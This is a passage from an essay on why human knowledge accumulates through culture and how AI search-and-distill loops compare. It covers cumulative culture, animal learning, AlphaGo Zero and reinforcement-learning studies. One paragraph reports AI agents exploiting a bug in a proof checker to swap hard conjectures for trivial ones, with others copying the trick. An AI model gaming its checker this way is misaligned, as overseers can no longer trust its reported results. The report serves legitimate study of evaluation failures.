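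Tools such as telescopes and lasers make discovery easier. In Mesoudi's second model, this makes knowledge start growing rapidly sooner but barely raises its limit. Halving the effort each attempt takes raised the limit only from 198 steps to 199. To raise it much further, a tool has to reduce how much researchers need to learn, or how long it takes them to learn it.

Many tools also reduce how much a scientist has to learn. A biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one, so the biologist's training doesn't have to include what the builders know. Mokyr also points to printing and electronic media, which let people look things up instead of remembering them. In the lecture he adds AI, which he calls a fabulous research assistant. He worries more about institutions, such as governments that restrict research or keep out foreign scientists, than about running out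 of discoveries.

But Jones found that researchers started later even though they had print, then computers, then the internet. He suggests that more efficient education could overcome the growth of knowledge, though he expects a physiological limit to how fast people can learn. His estimates allow a very rough guess at how far away the ceiling might be. If the age at which great innovators start kept rising by eight years a century, from 31 in 2000, it would reach 65 in about 2425. It would pass 40 in about 2110, and more than half of the twentieth century's great innovators did their most important work before they were 40.

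## Was it culture or better brains that gave humans their power?

Young chimpanzees learn from older ones how to fish for termites with sticks, but each generation ends up with much the same skills as the last. Humans, by contrast, had settled almost every habitat on land outside Antarctica by about 5,000 years ago, according to *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011). Human researchers may one day run out of time to learn what they need, a problem chimpanzees have never had because they pass on so little.

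Our brains are three to four times as large as a chimpanzee's, and we also have far more culture. Researchers disagree about which mattered more. If culture did, large gains are possible without better individual minds, provided people find a better way to keep and share what they learn. If brains did, knowledge accumulates only when individual minds are good enough, and adding more minds below that threshold won't help. AI researchers have argued about this since 2008, because if a fairly small change in apes had such large effects, a small change in an AI system might too.

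### Hanson and Yudkowsky on why chimpanzees fell behind

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held the first long debate on the question, mostly on a blog they shared. In *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008), two observers who have never seen an intelligent being discuss what early humans might achieve. The Skeptic argues that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with these humans, should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer replies that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything it could offer in return would be worth. The Believer admits to not knowing why but offers several guesses, including that learning may compound during childhood, or that a single missing part may make the difference between walking and flying.

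Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how a tiny change can have such an effect. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 further splits on average, the reaction dies out. Enrico Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006 in December 1942, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. The two figures differ by about 0.1%.

Hanson accepts that there was a threshold but thinks it was for culture. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson, 2011), he argues that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of the traits that support it. Humans had language, free hands and a wide range over which to use what they learned. Once humans had crossed the threshold, chimpanzees could neither copy them nor work usefully beside them, so humans took nearly everything. Farming and industry spread differently because latecomers could copy them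 and still gain a great deal.

Hanson also argues from timing. Whatever first set humans apart made their ability to support a larger population grow faster, but did not raise it immediately. A brain that was simply better at hunting should have raised it at once, so he infers that any important changes in the brain mainly helped innovations spread.

This explains how a small lead could turn into complete dominance. But human children pick up language from the people around them, while chimpanzees don't, even when people raise them. Hanson's explanation therefore also requires some change in the brain, though it could be a narrow one.

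Yudkowsky himself gives culture a large role in later human history. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he doubts that the hundredfold growth in population after the invention of farming produced a hundred times as much accumulated thought. He gives more credit to two developments that didn't need a new kind of brain: writing, which he thinks grew out of records of debts, and specialists who could spend their lives on one subject.

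### Explorers who died where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage. He had a select crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and when food ran short the men tried to leave on foot. All of them died, mainly of starvation and scurvy.

The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. Their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". Boyd and colleagues describe some of what a person had to know to live there. Hunters had no good wood for their bows, so they strengthened them by lashing a web of sinew to the back. To catch a seal, a hunter laid a bit of down over its breathing hole and waited in the dark, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. Franklin's men had two years to work out such things and failed. When Roald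 Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his whole crew survived.

Franklin's expedition is an imperfect test, because he had more than a hundred men, while the Inuit of the region lived in small groups. The land might not have fed his crew even if they had known how to hunt. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because they lost skills that their grandparents had used. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They could not hunt caribou and caught few fish, though the streams were full of them. They remembered the tools but could not work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how. The group took up the tools at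 once, and its numbers began to grow.

The Polar Inuit clearly needed the technology they lost, which answers an objection archaeologists raised about Tasmania, that people may give up a technology because they no longer need it. Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone cannot explain how humans live in so many places, and the evidence supports them.

But all these cases compare people with other people. Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik in two winters because he had a human brain, and a chimpanzee in his place would have learned very little. The lost explorers show that a human brain is not enough without the right culture, but they don't show how good a brain has to be to take part in culture at all.

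### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues could find no convincing case of animals learning from one another to build up a complex skill that none of them could have learned alone. Two experiments published in 2024 came closer to showing this than any before them.

In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all, a box that released food if a chimpanzee fetched a ball, held open a drawer, put the ball inside and closed the drawer. None of them solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill.

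Alice Bridges and colleagues did something similar in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*. Their bees had to push one tab out of the way before they could push a second one to reach sugar water. Bees that had up to 24 days to work this out alone failed. Even the bees trained as demonstrators learned the first step only when given an extra reward for it. Yet about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

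So animals can learn from others what they probably wouldn't have discovered themselves, and this doesn't take a large brain. In both experiments, however, people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal. The others copied that skill, and none improved it and passed on the better version. The experiments show faithful transmission, but a ratchet also requires animals that can invent.

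In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman compared human culture with animal traditions and other forms of non-genetic inheritance in animals. They found that other species also accumulate changes and copy accurately, but that only human culture is open-ended in what it can come to include. An animal tradition may improve for a while and then stop, while people went on from stone tools to law and algebra.

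If Morgan and Feldman are right, asking whether a species has cumulative culture is too crude a test, and we still need to explain why other animals' culture stops accumulating when ours doesn't. They look for the answer in how people think, so their explanation also involves the brain, though the ability they have in mind need not be general cleverness.

### Why didn't other animals evolve more culture?

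Paul Christiano's 2018 essay on how suddenly AI might advance gives an influential explanation of why natural selection didn't favour culture in more species, despite its usefulness. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) quotes the essay at length. Christiano argues that the abilities a chimpanzee needs to survive and reproduce overlap only slightly with those needed for science or technology. Selection doesn't favour traits for their benefits to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing by passing on what they know. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture but that selection didn't favour. AI developers constantly test their systems for usefulness, so Christiano expects AI to improve more steadily than our ancestors did.

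Ngo, also an AI researcher, weighs three explanations for the lack of advanced culture in animals and gives rough odds that each is the most important one:

- Culture isn't much use to a species until its other mental and social abilities are close to ours (40%).
- Culture would be useful, but selection doesn't directly favour it (45%). This is Christiano's explanation.
- The necessary skills are too complex for such a species to evolve (15%).

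The first explanation depends on how accurately animals copy. Suppose that each generation has a probability *p* of passing a skill on correctly. The skill then lasts for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) generations. If the group also invents one new skill per generation, the number of skills it holds will level off at the same figure:

| Chance of passing a skill on | Generations a skill lasts | Skills the group ends up with |
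|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 100 | 100 |

Going from 50% to 90% adds eight skills, while going from 90% to 99% adds ninety. Ngo cites work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland that points the same way. A species whose memory and attention improved steadily would benefit little for a long time and then a great deal. In that case the jump would come from how culture works, not from a failure of selection.

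Ngo also doubts that selfishness can explain much, since many animals help their relatives. Teaching could have begun within families and spread from there.

Another obstacle is consistent with both explanations. Stout and Hecht (2017) report an argument by Boyd and Richerson that cumulative culture is rare because the mechanisms for learning from others are hard to evolve. Henrich describes this as a start-up problem. A large brain for learning from others is worth having only if the others know something worth learning, and they won't until they have such brains too. He speculates that our ancestors got past this because they lived on the ground, where their hands were free, they came across tools that others had left, and predators forced them into larger groups.

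On this account, the ability to learn culture is of little use to the first animal that has it, but very useful to a group whose members all have it. A breeder who selected whole groups might therefore produce this ability gradually. Ngo imagines someone breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization. He thinks Christiano would expect fairly smooth progress, while he himself leaned slightly towards expecting a jump like the human one, though he calls his odds very rough and nobody can run the experiment.

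### Ngo and Yudkowsky in 2021

By the time Ngo debated Yudkowsky in 2021, he had moved closer to Christiano's view. He thought the basic workings of the brain had probably not changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and there was so little time. He attributed the difference to brain size, a rich cultural environment and small adaptations in what infants want and notice. For example, babies attend closely to speech and like to imitate.

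If this is right, chimpanzees that shared humans' interest in learning from others and grew up surrounded by as much culture should be able to do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. Ngo found the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain. These results don't test the prediction properly, because Washoe had a human upbringing but lacked the human interest in imitation.

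Yudkowsky had argued for a broader change shortly before, in comments on Christiano's essay. He wrote that selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, and that much the same brains later built nuclear power plants. A small number of genetic changes must therefore have made our ancestors better at a very wide range of things. This is a good argument that the human brain is unusually general. But nobody went straight from handaxes to power plants, and the people who built the plants had learned physics from others. Selection may have produced a general ability to learn what other people know, which is what Hanson and Ngo had in mind.

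Yudkowsky had a more detailed account of what chimpanzees lack, but he declined to give it because he thought a correct description of general intelligence would help people build dangerous AI. His side of the argument therefore lacks a mechanism that others can check.

### A new channel between generations?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope made the boldest case for culture. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responded to Nate Soares's prediction that AI systems will at some point become much more capable across many fields at once. Soares had cited human evolution as a precedent.

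Pope argues that in other species almost everything an animal learns dies with it, and only genes carry information to the next generation. But a brain learns far faster than genes change. Once humans could pass on even a small part of what they had learned, progress was bound to speed up enormously, without any sudden improvement in the brain. AI developers don't throw away billions of lifetimes of learning in this way, so they have no similar gain to make. He concludes that human evolution is not evidence for or against a sudden leap in AI, although he thinks one could happen for other reasons, such as AI doing AI research.

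He supports this with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution makes one. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn becomes a lasting part of their culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes:

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

The result depends almost entirely on that fraction, which is a guess. If only one part in a billion lasted, culture would be no faster than genes. The calculation also counts one update in one brain as equal to one generation of selection across a whole species, and it's hard to say what would make them equal. Culture clearly changes faster than genes, but we can't tell from these figures how sudden the change had to be.

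Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, disputed the first premise. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes, including imitation and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. About a tenth of the neurons in some regions of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this as a sign that animals could pass a lot of information between generations long before humans existed. If so, it's strange that other animals gained so little from it.

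He suggests that our ancestors may already have had the capacity to transmit enough information but lacked something worth transmitting. In his example, an ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits gains the power to cast a spell. Finding those bits would cause a sudden leap without any increase in that capacity. Language might have been a discovery of this kind.

Kulveit doesn't show that this happened, and the monkey neurons are weak evidence for a wide channel, since monkeys are rather poor imitators. One commenter objected that without language, none of his other channels can carry much general knowledge. That may be true, but then language was the crucial step, and we don't know how suddenly it appeared or how much the brain had to change first. Pope's conclusion depends on knowing why the human leap happened, and Kulveit is right that we don't understand this well enough.

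In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (Mowshowitz, 2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the way Pope used evidence. He argues that if humans had reached civilization through millions of years of slow, steady progress, we would surely have thought a sudden leap in AI less likely. The leap humans did make must therefore be at least weak evidence for a sudden leap in AI.

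Pope answered with probabilities. How far an observation should change our minds depends on the ratio

P(human leap | minds in general tend to leap) / P(human leap | they don't)

If the new channel was bound to cause a leap anyway, both probabilities are close to 1, so their ratio is too, and the observation is not evidence either way. This logic is correct, but if we are only half sure that the channel would have been enough, the second probability is about 0.5, and the human leap doubles the odds that minds tend to leap. Mowshowitz's objection therefore succeeds to the extent that Kulveit's does. What happened to our ancestors is weak evidence about other minds, because several explanations fit it.

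### Could enough chimpanzees replace one better mind?

A group of people can make up for much of what its members lack individually. The short-lived video-game players described earlier did about as well in a chain of eight as one player with unlimited lives. But every player could understand the game and read the messages. Chimpanzees are a harder test, because we can't assume they could understand what the others had learned.

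Henrich's model gives one answer. In that model, *a*/*b* measures how hard a skill is to copy, and the hardest skill that a group of N learners can keep has a ratio of ln N + 0.577. There are perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees in the world. Suppose that each could copy the best performer among all of them, instead of only those in its own community:

| Learners | Hardest skill the group can keep (*a*/*b*) |
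|---|---|
| 100 (one community) | 5.2 |
| 200,000 (all chimpanzees) | 12.8 |
| 8 billion (as many as there are people) | 23.4 |

So having more learners does help, but a species that learns less well needs far more of them. Suppose a skill has a ratio of 10 for people and 20 for chimpanzees, who find it harder to copy. Keeping the skill going would take about 12,000 people or about 270 million chimpanzees, which is some 22,000 chimpanzees for each person. The ratios are invented, but in this model any fixed difference in how well two species learn multiplies the number of learners needed.

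Even this overstates the effect of group size. Henrich's model assumes that results have no upper limit, so in a large enough group someone will always get lucky and match or beat the best. That is reasonable for arrows but much less so for calculus. The luckiest chimpanzee in 8 billion might still learn no calculus, because group size makes no difference if no member can take even the first step.

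Yudkowsky's reactor suggests a second reason why having more chimpanzees might not help. Suppose that each chimpanzee who knows a new trick passes it on to half a chimpanzee on average. Then the trick reaches an average of two animals, including its inventor, before it disappears (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). A thousand times as many chimpanzees would produce a thousand times as many inventions, but each would still die out after reaching about two animals. If each chimpanzee passed the trick on to slightly more than one other, some inventions would spread and others could build on them. In this example, whether a trick spreads depends on how well each animal learns and how many others it meets, and a larger total population changes neither.

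A larger population also contains more exceptional individuals, but this advantage grows slowly. If ability follows a normal distribution, the most able of 200,000 individuals will be about 4.4 standard deviations above average, and the most able of 8 billion about 6.3. Multiplying the population by 40,000 therefore adds less than two standard deviations. That could matter a lot within a species whose members can mostly learn what a few discover. It would not help chimpanzees much if the rest could not learn what an exceptional one had found.

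A larger group can therefore make up for its members' lower ability only if each member can do part of the work and use the others' results. Chimpanzees can do this with a puzzle box that someone has taught one of them to open, but there is no sign that they can do it with science.

### Common ground

Hanson and Ngo both accept that the human brain had to differ from a chimpanzee's before people could accumulate much culture. Yudkowsky agreed in 2021 that new ways of thinking, which required no new brain hardware, helped people get from handaxes to nuclear plants. Both sides can therefore accept that some change in the brain made open-ended culture possible and that culture then accounted for most of humanity's power. This fits the evidence that innate capacity has changed little, if at all, since modern science began.

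They still disagree about what changed in the brain. If the change was a set of small adaptations for learning from others, a mind that already has them may have no similar leap left to make. If it was an improvement in general thinking, further improvements beyond the human level could be possible, and a mind that had them would be as hard for people to follow as we are for chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky expects more thresholds, because the one case we know, humans, had at least one. Ngo thinks the human threshold was so sharp partly because our ancestors had to build their culture from nothing. If another intelligent species had been there to teach them, they would have developed more gradually. AI systems can learn from humans, and people can do whatever the systems can't yet do, so Ngo expects fewer sudden jumps in AI's effect on the world.

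## Where do AI search-and-distill loops differ from the human one?

AI systems don't have to build a culture from nothing, because they can start with ours. Once they have absorbed what people know, though, further progress has to come from new searches, and human history may suggest how that will go. The argument from precedent has four steps:

1. People have repeated search and distillation for centuries.
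2. Over that time their knowledge grew enormously, while their innate capacity stayed about the same.
3. AI loops are like the human one.
4. So AI loops will make systems know more, but they won't improve the quality of the systems' thinking.

The history is accurate, at least for the four centuries of modern science, but the conclusion would go too far even if the two loops were exactly alike. Schooling improved people's trained thinking, so an AI loop that worked like ours should improve the trained thinking of AI systems. At most, the precedent suggests that anything in AI systems that corresponds to a newborn's capacity will not improve.

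Whether it suggests even that depends on how alike the loops are. Learning changes a person's brain but not the genes that build the next one, and natural selection had too little time to change those much. The precedent applies to AI systems only if they face a similar obstacle. The loops differ on five points that affect this:

| | Human science | AI training loop |
|---|---|---|
| Does training change the searcher? | It changes the student, but not the brain of the next newborn | It changes the parameters that guide the next search |
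| Is the searcher's size fixed? | Yes, within narrow limits | No, developers can build a larger model |
| Must each newcomer relearn everything? | Yes | No, a copy starts with all that the original learned |
| How much can one searcher pass to another? | A sentence every few seconds | Every parameter, if both are copies of the same model |
| Who or what checks the results? | Other researchers and experiments | Software in mathematics and programming, less reliable judges elsewhere |

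### What AlphaGo Zero distilled

AlphaGo Zero is a useful comparison because its loop ran until it stopped working. For each Go position, the program's network estimated how likely a skilled player was to choose each move and how likely the player to move was to win. According to Ord's account for Forethought, each round began with 25,000 games between two copies of the network, which searched ahead before every move. Training then shifted the move estimates towards the moves the search favoured, and the win estimates towards the actual results.

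After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, the network could no longer meaningfully improve at predicting what its own search would find. The final program had an estimated Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter being roughly the level of a human professional.

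The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

The gap here is 2,130 rating points, which implies that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against itself with search. That figure is an extrapolation, but the difference is clearly huge. Distillation had taught the network to play like a professional without looking ahead, but most of the strength that search added was not distilled into it. The best human players rated in the low 3,000s, so the program was far stronger than they were only when it could search.

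The rating with search matters more for the argument from precedent. The search method stayed the same from round to round, but the search became far stronger because the network guiding it had improved. Greater speed or more copies can't explain that. Repeated search and distillation therefore made the system play Go better for a given amount of searching. It's harder to say whether the system had become a better thinker or only knew more about Go, since it could only play Go.

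### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it has earned a reward. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training favours the attempts that succeeded. One widely used method scores each attempt against the others:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

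If one of eight attempts succeeds, that attempt scores about 2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38. If all eight fail, none scores higher than the others, and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries will fail all eight attempts more than 90% of the time. The method can therefore reinforce only solutions the model already finds occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much this matters by comparing models before and after training. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. With one attempt it measures reliability, and with hundreds it gives a rough idea of what the model can do at all. One experiment trained a model with seven billion parameters on competition mathematics:

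| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On held-back test problems similar to those it trained on, the model's single-attempt score rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while its score for 256 attempts fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In a separate comparison on 30 competition problems, another trained model solved 19 at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 plus four others.

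Learning from a stronger teacher had the opposite effect. A model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable system, solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given.

Yue and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning worked so much better for Go than for language models because a language model can produce vastly more responses than a Go player has moves. A model that began with random text would hardly ever earn a reward, so it has to begin with what it learned from human writing. Responses that stray far from this usually fail, so training keeps the model close to what it could already do.

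Later work has mostly supported them, with some exceptions. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared twenty released models with the reasoning models they had started from. Developers limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may write, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Yang therefore divided each improvement into three parts: finishing within the limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems on which the starting model had finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. To allow for luck, he subtracted the starting model's successes on problems that the trained model always got wrong.

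These newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. For sixteen of the models, the starting model already had enough room within the limit, and greater reliability added 3.2 points on average in physics. For the other four, finishing within the limit added 7.8 points. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. The starting model often solved them when given more attempts, so most of these apparent gains were luck. Only five held up as real improvements in physics.

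The main evidence on the other side comes from much longer training. The ProRL paper reported that its method enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. In Yang's tests of a later version, ProRL v2, the whole gain in physics at its training limit came from finishing within that limit. ProRL v2 reliably solved three problems that its starting model always got wrong, and the reverse happened on none. Yang's definition of a newly solved problem is strict, because it excludes problems on which the starting model ran out of room. Including them would raise the newly solved share for ProRL v2 to 6.7 points, although the starting model might have solved some of them with more room. Across all twenty models, longer training was only weakly related to reliable new solutions.

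Models that use tools may gain more from reinforcement learning. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in order, such as finding out who directed a film and then that person's nationality. Out of 100 such questions, the base model answered 77 correctly at least once in 64 attempts, and the model trained with reinforcement learning answered 81. A copy trained to imitate expert examples on the same problems answered 73. On mathematics, which was not part of the training, the base model and the reinforcement-learning model both solved 84.

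The rise from 77 to 81 comes from five questions gained and one lost. If the training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Reinforcement learning beat imitation on nine questions and lost on one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. So the experiment gives good evidence that reinforcement learning worked better than imitation, but weaker evidence that it taught the model anything new.

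Reliability and ability are hard to tell apart when problems are long. Suppose a proof has 100 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it will succeed more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times in ten. Nobody would notice the first model's rare success, so greater reliability at familiar steps would look like a new ability to prove theorems. It would be one for practical purposes, and the finished proof could become training data for the next round.

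These experiments also used fairly small models, with at most 32 billion parameters. According to Genewein and colleagues, leading companies have begun to use as much computing power for later training as for the initial learning from text, or more. They list recent AI results that go beyond what people knew, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, so large searches can make new discoveries. We can't tell from these results how much of the ability to find them came from reinforcement learning.

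### Larger models and better designs

When an AI model can't absorb any more, its developer can build a larger one and train it on everything that earlier searches found, whereas centuries of physics did not give later physicists larger brains. AlphaGo Zero's network stopped improving at the size used, and a larger network might have kept improving for longer.

Larger models take more compute both to train and to run. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates the compute for initial training as the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Developers usually increase both by the same factor, so ten times as much training compute produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which needs about 3.2 times as much compute for an answer of the same length. If every round of a loop needed a larger model, the searches would also take more compute. A loop could stall for this reason even if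 the developers knew how to continue it.

AI systems can also help improve the design of their successors. Genewein and colleagues treat code and hardware as a system's genes, and suggest that changes to these could matter much more for AI than genetic changes have mattered for people since *Homo sapiens* appeared.

The gains so far that Ord describes in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 podcast interview, are less dramatic. An AI system at DeepMind found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, which he guesses might make the next generation of chips one part in a thousand faster. AI systems have since taken over much more of the programming. Even a small improvement in design matters for the argument from precedent because it changes the next model's starting point. If we count the untrained design as the equivalent of a newborn, human teaching has never changed the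 starting point in a similar way.

### Copies instead of newborns

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems. One is exact copying, which preserves what a model has learned as well as its code. The others are faster input and output, faster thinking, a larger working memory, the ability to move to another computer, and the sharing of experience between systems.

Mesoudi argues that knowledge has a ceiling because each person has to learn it again. This ceiling doesn't apply to copies of an AI model, because developers only have to train the model once.

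AI hasn't entirely eliminated the work of acquiring knowledge. If developers adopt a very different design, they usually have to train the new model from scratch. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives a rough figure of ten trillion tokens for a model like GPT-4. A person reading 250 words a minute nonstop would need more than 50,000 years to read that much. Computers process the text far faster, but they have to repeat the work for each new model trained from scratch.

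Current models also lose much of what they find out. According to Genewein and colleagues, developers usually freeze the parameters after training, and researchers are still looking for good ways to let a model keep learning. If a copy of a model works out something useful while answering a question, the discovery is lost unless someone stores it, just as a canoe builder's knowledge is lost if the builder dies without passing it on.

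Exact copying also prevents improvement. If every learner is a perfect copy, none does better or worse than the original. In Henrich's equation, *a* and *b* are then both zero, so skill stays the same however many copies there are. Developers can create variety by having the copies try different answers, but reinforcement learning often makes a model's answers more alike. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output more random to match the variety of its base model, but this helped only slightly, and the trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts.

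### How much can one mind tell another?

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can. Copies of a model can each train on different data and then average their parameter changes, so every copy learns from all the data. This works because corresponding parameters do the same job in each copy. People's brains are all wired differently, so one person's connection strengths would be no use to anyone else, even if we could read them out. So a physicist has to explain an idea in words, and a student has to rebuild it from the explanation.

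As a rough estimate, suppose a sentence carries 100 bits of information. Ord gives a trillion parameters as a typical size for a model like GPT-4. If copies of such a model exchanged only one bit per parameter, they would pass on the equivalent of ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need nearly 1,600 years to say that many.

But the number of bits doesn't measure how much anyone has learned. Many changes to the parameters are tiny or repeat one another, while a sentence about where to put the capacitor might have saved a laser builder months of work. Genewein and colleagues also point out that even a complete recording of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to make them.

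An AI's searches may supply very little information. A reward of zero or one contains at most one bit, no matter how long the attempt was. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the reward contains about 0.08 bits on average. AlphaGo Zero learned much more from each game, because the search gave it an improved set of probabilities for every move, even in games it lost. Every game also had a winner, so there was always a result to learn from. A language model that fails at a hard problem eight times has neither improved probabilities for each step nor a successful attempt to learn from. This may be another reason why the loop worked so well for Go, and why learning from a teacher's full reasoning can add more than a reward for the final answer.

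Being able to say so little to one another may also have helped people think. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep models and abstract concepts partly because of this limit. AI systems that can share everything might have less need for a concept as compact as the derivative. Current models learn our concepts from our writing, and nobody knows whether that is enough for them to form good concepts of their own.

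### Who checks the answers?

A scientific community may take years to find out whether a result is correct. A computer can check a formal proof or test a program without waiting for referees, so an AI loop can go through many rounds in the time human review takes. This only helps in subjects where software can evaluate answers. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gives the example of writing a persuasive email to a regulator, where a developer can't send 10,000 versions to find out which one works.

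Checking is imperfect even in mathematics. A program that compares only final answers will also reward lucky guesses and mistakes that cancel out. Yue and colleagues read one trained model's solutions to the hardest competition problems it could sometimes solve. The model had found the right answer to six problems, but for two of them none of the reasoning was sound. Training on every solution with a correct answer would have taught bad methods along with good ones.

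A powerful search can also find faults in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others began doing the same. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organizers, but could not stop the cheating. More generally, once systems are better than people, it becomes hard to tell whether a new version is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem*. Human scientists also exploit bad measures of success, but they seldom search for loopholes on this scale.

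Without a good check on its output, the loop can make a model worse. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unselected output stop improving and may deteriorate. They expect the supply of high-quality human text to run out later this decade, so developers will depend more on model-generated text. Searching longer and keeping only the best results could produce good training material, as it did for Go, but someone or something has to recognize which results are best.

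In the natural sciences, the check is often an experiment. An AI system may propose thousands of hypotheses in a day, but a chemical reaction takes as long for an AI researcher as for a human one, which removes some of the AI's advantage in speed.

Experiments may also be necessary for forming new concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss the *abstraction barrier*, a hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can combine our concepts but not go beyond them. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but containing only what people knew before Newton, and think it highly unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. They are probably right, but no seventeenth-century scientist could have done that either. It took people more than two centuries of experiments, new mathematics and teaching. The model in the thought experiment gets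 only a single round of training, and a loop that could perform experiments and learn from them might do better.

### How soon could the loop stall?

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the method that worked for Go a less than 50% chance of working for language models, and perhaps as little as 10%. AlphaGo Zero kept improving for more than a thousand rounds, but he thought a language model might get stuck on the first. In the Forethought essay, he adds that each round might take too long, the loop might need too many rounds, or engineers might spend years removing obstacles. He still thought there was a substantial chance that something similar would succeed, because language models now have both quick intuition and a way to improve it by reasoning at length.

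Even a loop that keeps working could slow down as the remaining problems get harder. The 18-fold increase in researchers that kept Moore's Law going took decades of training and hiring. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year, at the same cost. That would make up for problems that take much more thinking, but not for slow experiments. They also consider whether money, energy or chips could run out, whether neural networks are the wrong approach, and whether governments might deliberately slow the work down. How much each of these bottlenecks matters is, in their view, an open question.

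By 2026 the discussion had moved from loops that train a single model to AI systems that take part in AI research. In 80,000 Hours' later episode, Ord said he thought it unlikely but credible that this would cause an intelligence explosion. Research involves much more than programming, and he saw little evidence that AI systems could decide which changes to a basic design would solve its long-standing problems. Even instantaneous programming might not bring advanced AI much closer.

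If AI systems could do everything that human researchers do, Ord would find an explosion quite plausible but not certain. Nearly everyone expects progress to level off eventually, but people disagree about whether it will speed up first or whether each improvement will already be harder to get than the last. Ord mentions researcher Tom Davidson's estimate that five years' worth of progress might happen in one year before it levels off. He thinks people might or might not still be able to control the resulting systems.

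## What happens when AI systems pass knowledge to one another?

A search-and-distill loop can train one model repeatedly, but science depends on many people learning from one another. Researchers have therefore built small communities of artificial agents to test whether knowledge accumulates in them as it does among people.

An agent can leave a note for other agents or add to a memory they share. Like a book in a library, the text can outlast its author, but each reader has to find it, understand it and read it again next time. Developers can also train a model on what other models have found, which changes its *weights*, or parameters. This is more like schooling, because the model can then use what it has learned without looking it up.

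### Learning by watching

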